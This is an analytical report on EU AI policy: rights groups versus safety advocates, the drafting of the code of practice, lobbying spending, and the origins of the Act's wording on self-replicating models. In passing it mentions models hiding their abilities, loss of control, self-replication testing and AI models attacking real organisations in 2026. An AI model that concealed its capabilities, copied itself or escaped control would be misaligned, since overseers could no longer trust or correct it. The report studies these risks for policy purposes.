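| AI omnibus, July 2026 | Binds companies and regulators |
| Parliament's debate, 22 October 2026 | None |
| Parliament's resolution, 12 November 2026 | Binds neither the Commission nor the Council |
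| Leaders' meeting in Dublin, 13 November 2026 | Political only; the EU treaties do not let the leaders make laws |

The November resolution came from an own-initiative report, which the Parliament uses to give its opinion rather than to formally request a law. Opening treaty negotiations would require a Council decision, as would PauseAI's proposed ban on training. MEPs can press for such a decision through questions and budget negotiations, much as Dutch MPs use motions to press their government.

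## How rights organisations received the argument

Rights organisations and safety organisations both wanted binding duties for AI developers, and neither trusted the companies to regulate themselves. But rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now fought hardest over police and border uses of AI, and many rights campaigners thought warnings about human extinction did more harm than good.

### The objection to talk of extinction

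Rights organisations most often complain that a hypothetical disaster draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the effects of AI models on human rights were "not theoretical or long-term existential risks" but were already happening.

The campaign network Avaaz published several such cases alongside its 2023 joint letter, *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*. A Dutch system for predicting which children might commit crimes misjudged a third of those it assessed, and the police wrongly registered more than 800 children. In Croatia, a system gave women with young children a lower employability score but did not take children into account for men. Campaigners with cases like these do not need forecasts to justify a law, and may resent politicians who would rather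 discuss superintelligence.

Another complaint is that warnings about extinction flatter AI companies by implying that their products are very powerful. The warnings can also shift influence towards technical experts. A job applicant can tell a member of parliament what a biased hiring tool did to her, but few people outside the laboratories and some research groups can test whether a model is hiding its abilities. If lawmakers treat hidden abilities as the main danger, they will depend on those few people for advice on what the law should require.

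A warning about catastrophic risk can be accurate and still distract from present harms, so these criticisms do not show that the risk is small. Safety organisations reply that lawmakers can address the two together, because the same duties on developers reduce both. FLI relied on this overlap in 2022, when it argued for rules on general-purpose AI mainly by citing documented bias.

### Joint work in 2022 and 2023

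Rights organisations and AI safety advocates agreed on enough to do some joint campaigning. In June 2022 Shrishak and Uuk, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI respectively, opened their article with a language model that Meta had recently released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes. Yet the draft AI Act placed all the responsibility for the safety of such systems on "users", its term for organisations that deploy AI. Shrishak and Uuk thought the Council's first compromise text still did not address the harm. They presented the gap as a danger to both fundamental rights and safety, so Shrishak did not have to take a position on extinction.

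About two weeks before the final negotiations of 2023, FLI and 11 other organisations signed a letter published on Avaaz's website. The signatories included the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a trade union federation and Corporate Europe Observatory. They demanded that organisations, including private companies, be required to assess how high-risk AI would affect fundamental rights before using it, and that negotiators not accept voluntary codes as sufficient regulation of general-purpose models.

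FLI had already made the second demand itself. The first mainly served the rights organisations. The signatories defended it by arguing that an assessment of one actual use is "more concrete to test", which was awkward for FLI because OpenAI and the Commission had made a similar argument in 2022 against regulating models. FLI could support both demands because a check on each use does not replace a check on the model. The letter does not mention extinction or loss of control.

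The final Act partly met both demands. It places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with a voluntary code to explain them. It requires fundamental rights impact assessments, but mainly from public authorities.

### The AI Now Institute's brief

In April 2023, a month after FLI's pause letter, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) called for developers to have their own duties. Another group of researchers wrote it, including staff of the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the power of technology companies, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It had 57 further signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

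AlgorithmWatch and Daniel Leufer of Access Now signed. So did four people from The Future Society and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following month. Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the 2021 Cambridge submission, also signed, but FLI did not.

Kak and colleagues reasoned from how companies build models, and wanted developers to answer for decisions they had made and would profit from. In one of their examples, a developer collects images through mass surveillance or takes people's photographs from the internet without consent. A facial recognition tool built with those images may then misidentify suspects from a racial minority. The developer has caused part of this harm before anyone chooses a use for the model, and the police force that buys the tool cannot undo that part. FLI reasoned mostly from what models might turn out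 to be able to do, and wanted developers to look for abilities that nobody had planned.

Both groups opposed the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. Kak and colleagues compared such disclaimers to online privacy notices, which usually fail to inform anyone. Both groups also wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI, but for different reasons. Kak and colleagues feared that lawmakers caught up in the "hype" about chatbots would overlook less prominent systems, such as adaptable statistical models that help to allocate welfare benefits. FLI feared that a narrow definition would miss more advanced future models. The computing threshold in the final Act addresses FLI's concern much better, because a welfare model would fall far below it.

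The two groups differed most over testing. Kak and colleagues wanted rigorous scrutiny before release, but warned that nobody had a stable standard for it and that narrow tests could become "a superficial checkbox exercise". For example, a facial recognition system can score well overall and still perform much worse for women and racial minorities. Kak and colleagues wanted civil society and independent researchers to help decide how to evaluate models. FLI wanted a certificate, and the warning about narrow tests applies to that too, especially for loss of control.

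### Testing the reply on particular rules

Some duties address both kinds of harm and others do not. The table compares how several rules in the Act and the code address a biased hiring tool and a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

| Rule | Biased hiring tool | Help with a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have duties whatever uses they rule out | Helps | Helps |
| Developers inform companies that build on the model | Helps the recruitment firm to look for bias | Little help if someone asks the model directly |
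| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public authorities must do one, but most private employers need not | No help |
| Independent evaluation under the code | Only if the developer has identified discrimination as a systemic risk | Normal practice |
| Reports of serious incidents | Cover breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Cover deaths and serious harm to health |
| Protection against theft of the model | Little help | Helps |

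The reply is strong for the rule that developers have duties at all, which the joint campaigns were about. It is weaker for rules that specify which dangers developers must look for. A laboratory that hires biologists to test for one danger learns nothing about the other. Someone therefore has to decide which risks every developer must examine, and the drafters of the code of practice decided this for the most capable models.

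### How discrimination left the compulsory list

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside loss of control. The European Commission published a second draft in December, which kept both among five risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. That draft already put privacy and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults among the risks that companies would only have to consider.

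In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to an optional list too. The table follows the two risks through the four versions.

| Version | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk | Listed as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Compulsory | Optional |
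| Final code, July 2025 | Compulsory | Companies must consider it, but need assess it further only if they find it systemic |

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, explains that the change affected more than the list. A company had to define an unacceptable level of danger for each compulsory risk, but it did not have to do so for discrimination. Outside evaluators would not make up for this omission, since they had to examine only the risks that the company had identified.

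Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues applied the draft code to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was apparently below the computing threshold, but the Commission could have moved it into the upper tier because so many people used it. If DeepSeek had then signed the code, it could have ignored outside testers' evidence that the model produced biased and harmful content. The company would have faced the strictest duties because its model was popular, but would not have had to examine the harms most likely to result from that popularity.

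Other organisations protested. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards had weakened considerably since the first draft. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, said that assessing serious risks to fundamental rights should not be optional.

### The chairs' reasons

The chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety policies that many companies already had. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, 16 organisations and individuals replied that all but one of the policies the chairs cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

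This exchange is the best evidence in the dispute for the distraction objection. Companies had written those policies largely to address dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The drafters therefore had procedures for catastrophic risk that developers already accepted but nothing comparable for discrimination, which put rights at a disadvantage even if nobody argued that they mattered less.

The chairs also argued that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, were better suited to these risks. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, they reasoned that a model's developer cannot know every way the model will be used, so the companies that build applications should be responsible for human rights violations. The three governments that opposed binding rules in 2023 had made much the same argument about every kind of risk.

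CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each. Suppose the medical assistant gives worse advice to patients who write in a minority dialect:

- **The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems** would not apply unless the app counted as high-risk.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines.
- **The Digital Markets Act**, which governs dominant online companies, has no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
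- **Data protection law** covers personal data, but how it applies to AI models is still partly unsettled.

A hiring tool built on another company's model is high-risk, but CDT pointed out that the tool's maker must manage only the risks it can reduce through its own design or by providing information, and it cannot retrain the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that often only the model's developer can inspect the training data. Outsiders were able to find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large image collection used for training, because it was open.

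The chairs' legal argument was stronger. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much older and smaller models discriminate too. On this reading, discrimination is a serious problem but usually not a systemic risk. CDT argued partly within this definition, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities.

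### The lawmakers' letter of March 2025

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. They came from four political groups in the Parliament and from Spain's Council presidency, for which Carme Artigas had led the talks. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they insisted that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

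They thought the chairs had confused two questions. The first is whether a model belongs in the upper tier, which depends on its capabilities or its reach. The second is which risks the provider of such a model must assess. It must assess every systemic risk the model may pose, and the definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights. Benifei and colleagues cited rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that the essential rules of a law must be in the law itself. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the Act through a code, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

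The negotiators' letter quotes the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights but leaves out the words about high-impact capabilities that the chairs relied on. A court would have to give effect to both. The negotiators' account of what they meant carries some weight, especially as it came from both institutions, but it is hard to confirm because trilogue records are thin. Their complaint about democracy is more persuasive. The nine appointed experts who drafted the safety chapter had decided which risks companies could skip, even though the law named those risks, and this is the shift of power to specialists that rights campaigners feared.

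The two movements partly overlapped in this dispute. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the civil society letter, and neither letter asked the chairs to make loss of control optional. The critics mostly blamed industry. The civil society signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign it. Benifei told Fortune that he also saw pressure from the United States. After meeting the AI Office's experts, however, he was hopeful that the drafters would reverse the changes.

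### What the final code restored

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to draw on a list of examples when it looks for systemic risks. The list includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. But the company then keeps only the risks it finds to be systemic, and one essential condition is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

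The developer of the model behind the hiring tool must therefore consider discrimination. It might conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models, because older ones are just as biased, and assess it no further. It cannot use that argument to avoid assessing loss of control. The chairs had not changed their view of the law either, and in July 2025 they urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

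The MEP Benifei said that companies had obtained "important concessions" and had no excuse for not following the code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and four other MEPs alleged that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. Axel Voss wrote that the group still thought the code narrowed the Act. WITNESS concluded in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the private sector's interests had come before civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

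### Hacked systems and delayed protections in 2026

In July 2026, AI models attacked real organisations, which made it harder to dismiss loss of control as theoretical. Loss of control, like discrimination, was now a present harm, though human extinction remained a forecast.

The omnibus, which became law the same month, gave rights organisations a different reason for concern. It delayed protections for job applicants and people at borders, but not the duties for the most capable models. This seems to fit the distraction objection, but the Commission had proposed the delay eight months before the incidents. The omnibus also banned "nudifying" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, two of the harms that the letter's civil society signatories had wanted the code to cover.

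There is little evidence that the main rights organisations changed their position on catastrophic risk in 2026. The clearest shift came from WeMove Europe, with its August petition for a pause. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had signed the 2023 letter with FLI, responded to von der Leyen's support for a slowdown by criticising the Commission's deregulation.

Some lawmakers combined the two causes more easily. Sergey Lagodinsky and Voss both signed the March 2025 letter defending fundamental rights. In October 2026 Lagodinsky proposed a treaty to restrain the most powerful AI systems, and Voss called for international inspections.

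## Money, access and the evidence of influence

The safety organisations have rich donors, and some critics suspect that billionaires' money put catastrophic risk on the EU's agenda. But these organisations spend far less on lobbying in Brussels than the technology companies do. It is harder to establish whether either side's efforts changed the law.

### Declared lobbying budgets

The EU's Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. In its entry, FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. It had six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff.

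In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German organisation that also monitors lobbying, added up the lobbying spending in the technology industry's entries. The total was €151 million a year, over 50% more than four years earlier (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

| Registrant | Declared annual spending on EU lobbying |
|---|---|
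| Technology industry as a whole | €151 million |
| Meta | €10 million |
| Microsoft | €7 million |
| Apple | €7 million |
| FLI | €0.45 million |
| The Future Society | None declared |

The comparison is rough, partly because the industry's total covers every digital law, not just the AI Act. Non-profits have not had to give a lobbying budget since September 2021, so FLI volunteered its figure and The Future Society could leave its own out. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission. Companies report their own spending, and Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), a post by a Green member of the Parliament, complains that nobody effectively punishes false entries. Its newer figure of €73 million for the technology sector counts only companies that spend more than €1 million a year,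 so it does not mean that spending halved.

Even if FLI had spent ten times what it reported, Meta alone would still have spent more than twice as much.

### FLI's donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has far more money than its Brussels budget suggests. It spent $46.2 million worldwide in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Financial Statements*. Some of the grants may have gone to European groups, but the accounts do not list the recipients. In 2026, according to SpaceWar, it spent $8 million on a single advertising campaign in five American states, more than 15 times its declared EU spending for 2024.

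The best-known early donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million for research in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave much more. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) revealed the size of his gift and described FLI as building a network to focus governments on an AI apocalypse. A profile on the Effective Altruism Forum also lists $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and a total of about 1,500 donations by the end of 2022.

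Most of Buterin's money had left the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) books by the end of 2022. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show total assets of only $11.8 million at that date. In 2025, the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, which was 99% of its revenue. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. The accounts do not identify Lightcone's donors, though Buterin's gift is a plausible source of its funds.

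FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists no public funding and describes the Lightcone money as an unrestricted donation, so no donor has formally tied it to a particular policy. FLI is also unusually free of outside pressure, because it does not have to persuade thousands of members or a sceptical foundation each year that its work is worthwhile.

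### A website, a newsletter and draft articles

FLI's most visible product in Brussels is a reference website about the AI Act, which it has run since the early negotiations. Its staff describe the site as a source of "up-to-date developments and analyses". Readers can browse the Act article by article, which is easier than using the EU's own legal database. The address is the law's name followed by ".eu", so a visitor could easily mistake it for an official site, although the *About us* page names FLI and gives its register number.

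The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter* every two weeks. Issue #101, from spring 2026, opens with a summary of a POLITICO report on the failure of talks about delaying the Act. It reads like a news digest rather than a campaign leaflet, which is probably why it is useful to people who disagree with FLI. When Corporate Europe Observatory quoted Risto Uuk in 2025, it introduced him as the newsletter's curator.

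A service like this gives FLI a reason to contact officials and journalists when it has nothing to ask for, and some influence over which developments they notice. But there is no good way to measure the effect, since a civil servant may read the newsletter every fortnight without ever adopting one of FLI's positions.

Draft legal text is also cheap to produce, because one or two good lawyers can write it. An official who agrees with a campaigner still needs wording that fits the rest of the law, and FLI supplied some in 2022. The companies did the same on a larger scale. In 2023 Meta sent governments a 134-page imitation of the trilogue's four-column document, which replaced the draft agreement with "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for rewording dozens of provisions.

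### Politico's account of FLI's early work

A November 2022 Politico article, summarised by the Armenian outlet NEWS.am, credited lobbying by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with influencing some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act. It also said that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments against FLI. The institute had opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three, led by Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat.

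Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, called FLI's team pragmatic and praised its legal and technical expertise, though he found it sometimes too worried about technology. His opinion is useful because he worked on the text, but he was not neutral, since Voss had already proposed a version of FLI's approach to general-purpose AI.

The article also discussed the Commission's draft ban on AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods, a word Brakel thought would create loopholes. The rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, was pushing for a wider ban. The final Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This is the closest the early record comes to a success for FLI outside the rules on general-purpose models. But rights and consumer organisations also wanted a stronger ban, and Politico did not establish that Tudorache got the idea from Brakel.

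The article appeared weeks before the Council adopted its position and more than a year before the final deal. It is evidence that insiders took FLI seriously, but not that FLI caused the rules on systemic risk.

### Billionaires and effective altruism

People quoted by Politico worried about FLI's ties to Musk and to effective altruism. Musk, who had funded FLI, was laying off much of Twitter's staff at the time and had drawn the attention of regulators, which could make lawmakers nervous about meeting the group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize existential risk. Some feared, as many rights campaigners did, that this focus would distract from more urgent problems.

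In a later position paper, AlgorithmWatch cited the $336 million Open Philanthropy had put into AI safety research focused on alignment as a sign of how far the prospect of superintelligence had shaped priorities. Funding on that scale can influence policy without any lobbying. It pays for research posts, and when a government later needs someone to test a dangerous model, many of the qualified people will have held those posts.

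Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there. "Links" could mean anything from a past salary to attendance at a conference. The Commission also created the unit to supervise models with systemic risk, so it would have hired people interested in catastrophe whatever movement they belonged to. Still, these officials will help decide whether a developer's work on pathogens gets more scrutiny than its work on discrimination, and a shared background could affect that choice. That background cannot explain the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed before the office existed.

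Brakel answered the charge of distraction by saying that AI safety failures were already happening. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms built to maximise engagement. FLI calls itself independent, and its demands offer some support for that claim. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder and donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Mandatory outside certification would have burdened both companies. It is difficult to see what either man would have gained from the halt in training that FLI called for, although strict rules could suit companies that can afford to comply.

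The reply does not address the fact that a few wealthy people decided this danger deserved a permanent office in Brussels, a choice that campaigners with less wealthy sympathisers did not have. That is a fair complaint about how lobbying works, whether or not the danger is real.

### Industry's access to lawmakers and drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted the meetings on AI that EU politicians and officials had disclosed for 2023, up to the autumn.

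| Meetings on AI, 2023 | Total | With companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Parliament | 277 | 185 |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 |

All civil society organisations together had 12 of the Commission meetings, while Google alone had ten. The pattern continued after the Act became law. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies met the Commission 146 times and members of the Parliament 232 times, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025).

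Access to the drafters of the code of practice was also unequal. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Model providers, nearly half of them American, could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. About 350 other organisations could not, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes.

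In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers.

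Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, which works on catastrophic risk, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. There is also a practical case for the workshops, since only the developers know how they test their models. But that does not justify withholding the minutes, because nobody else could correct a misleading claim without them.

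The investigators' best evidence concerns large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for it to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it optional. The chairs gave their own legal reasons for the change, so the papers do not prove that lobbying caused it. But they do show a specific request, a date and a matching result, which is more evidence of influence than anyone has published for a safety organisation.

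### Rival explanations for the systemic-risk rules

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the main author of the Act's 2021 draft, told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in 2025 that ChatGPT's arrival created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". He also thinks politicians were keen to finish a law before their terms ended in 2024. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post critical of the Act, quotes him and adds FLI's pause letter and von der Leyen's 2023 speech to his account. Mazzini now doubts that the EU should have regulated AI technology at all, so he has a reason to present the rules as a product of panic.

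The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the binding duties on general-purpose AI well, but explains their content less well. Parliament's committees were already debating general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Its release did not settle the question at once either. Early in 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory still thought it "highly likely" that the question would be "pushed into the future", in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). The rapporteurs' own ambitions are the most obvious explanation for how public excitement turned into binding duties over the following months, since they controlled the text and had a proposal ready to build on.

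Scientists' warnings are hard to separate from advocacy, because FLI organised the letter that many of the scientists signed. The warnings also came late, since the rapporteurs promised rules for foundation models in April 2023, a month before the statement on extinction. They may have mattered more in the autumn, when the Parliament had to defend binding duties.

Rivalry between companies best explains why the strictest rules cover so few models. Mistral AI hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, to run its EU relations, and he argued that regulation would kill European models before they could compete. Google told governments that the rules should apply only to the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. A high computing threshold gave the European start-ups most of what they wanted and Google about half of what it wanted.

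Advocacy best explains which arguments were available to lawmakers when they decided to act. By 2023 they could draw on two years of arguments for placing duties on developers, from FLI, the Cambridge researchers, ALLAI and the signatories of the AI Now brief. Without those arguments, ChatGPT might have led only to a longer list of high-risk uses, or to labels on AI-generated text. But FLI was one of several groups making these arguments, and most of the others were not mainly worried about catastrophe.

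### Studies of lobbying on the Act

Academic studies have used different methods to study the question, several of which Wang reviews. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith used responses to the Commission's public consultation to compare what companies, campaigners and researchers wanted. Such a study can show who disagreed with whom and about what, but not who got what they wanted, because it stops before the negotiations begin.

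Palmiotto used process tracing to follow the protection of fundamental rights through successive versions of the Act. Process tracing reconstructs the sequence of events in one case and looks for evidence of each step. Comparing versions shows when a provision became stronger or weaker and in which institution, but evidence of the reason may have to come from elsewhere, such as a leaked paper or an interview.

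Wang's thesis applies process tracing to the rules on general-purpose AI, then uses congruence analysis to check which rival theory's predictions fit the record. If spending and meetings decided the outcome, the rules should have weakened when the largest companies lobbied hardest. Wang found that the text became stricter in the first half of 2023, at the height of that lobbying, and weakened only after European start-ups won over their governments. He attributes the start-ups' success to better access at home, more credible information and the appeal of technological sovereignty.

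Corporate Europe Observatory, by contrast, saw the same months as a victory for the large companies, because the rapporteurs had suggested classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk in March 2023 but had settled for lighter duties by June. The disagreement is over whether to compare the June text with the March suggestion, which was stronger, or with the Council's position, which was weaker.

Wang's design is suited to explaining why the rules weakened, and he mainly studies companies. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of the safety organisations. It would be difficult to do well because the records are poorest for the period that matters, before the trilogue on the AI Act ended in December 2023. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) explains that the Commission did not extend its disclosure rules to more than 1,400 officials, who must now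 publish their meetings and minutes, until December 2024.

### Tracing the words on self-copying models

The Act's clearest reference to a danger identified in AI safety research is in Recital 110, which lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks. The wording can be traced through Washington and the G7, although this is a likely place to find European advocates' words if they supplied any part of the law on catastrophic risk.

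| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments agreed by the White House and seven AI companies | The capacity of models to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" |
| October 2023 | Code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| 2024 | AI Act, Recital 110 | The same as the G7 code |

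Most of the recital's list closely matches the G7 code, including the reference to a single event that could affect an entire city. Its phrase about "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" matches the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British summit in November 2023. The recital also refers to "international approaches", which is consistent with these matches. The Commission takes part in the G7 and drafted the compromise on general-purpose models that winter, so it had access to both texts.

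Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team (later METR) at the Alignment Research Center, an American safety organisation, tested whether the model could replicate itself. Safety researchers had therefore made self-replication part of developers' testing a few months before it appeared in the White House list. No public draft shows who added it to that list. FLI may have encouraged EU negotiators to borrow from the international texts, but the wording reached the Act through governments.

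The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the European Parliament both proposed outside evaluation, but the Parliament did not copy FLI's wording. FLI's 2022 draft required a "notified body", while the Parliament's 2023 text referred to "independent experts". During the trilogue, Microsoft asked governments to remove the references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act lets providers choose internal testing. This matches Microsoft's request, although other opponents of the Parliament's text could also have brought it about.

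The requirement then returned in the code of practice. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code appeared, FLI updated its stated aim in the German lobby register to say that the code should make testing by qualified, independent third parties compulsory (Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025)). The code made such testing the normal practice. But the March draft already provided for outside evaluators, and FLI was not the only organisation that wanted them. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted outside evaluation much less than the rules on copyright, which may also explain why the clause survived. Comparing the comments each group sent to the chairs with the successive drafts would be the best way to find out why it survived.
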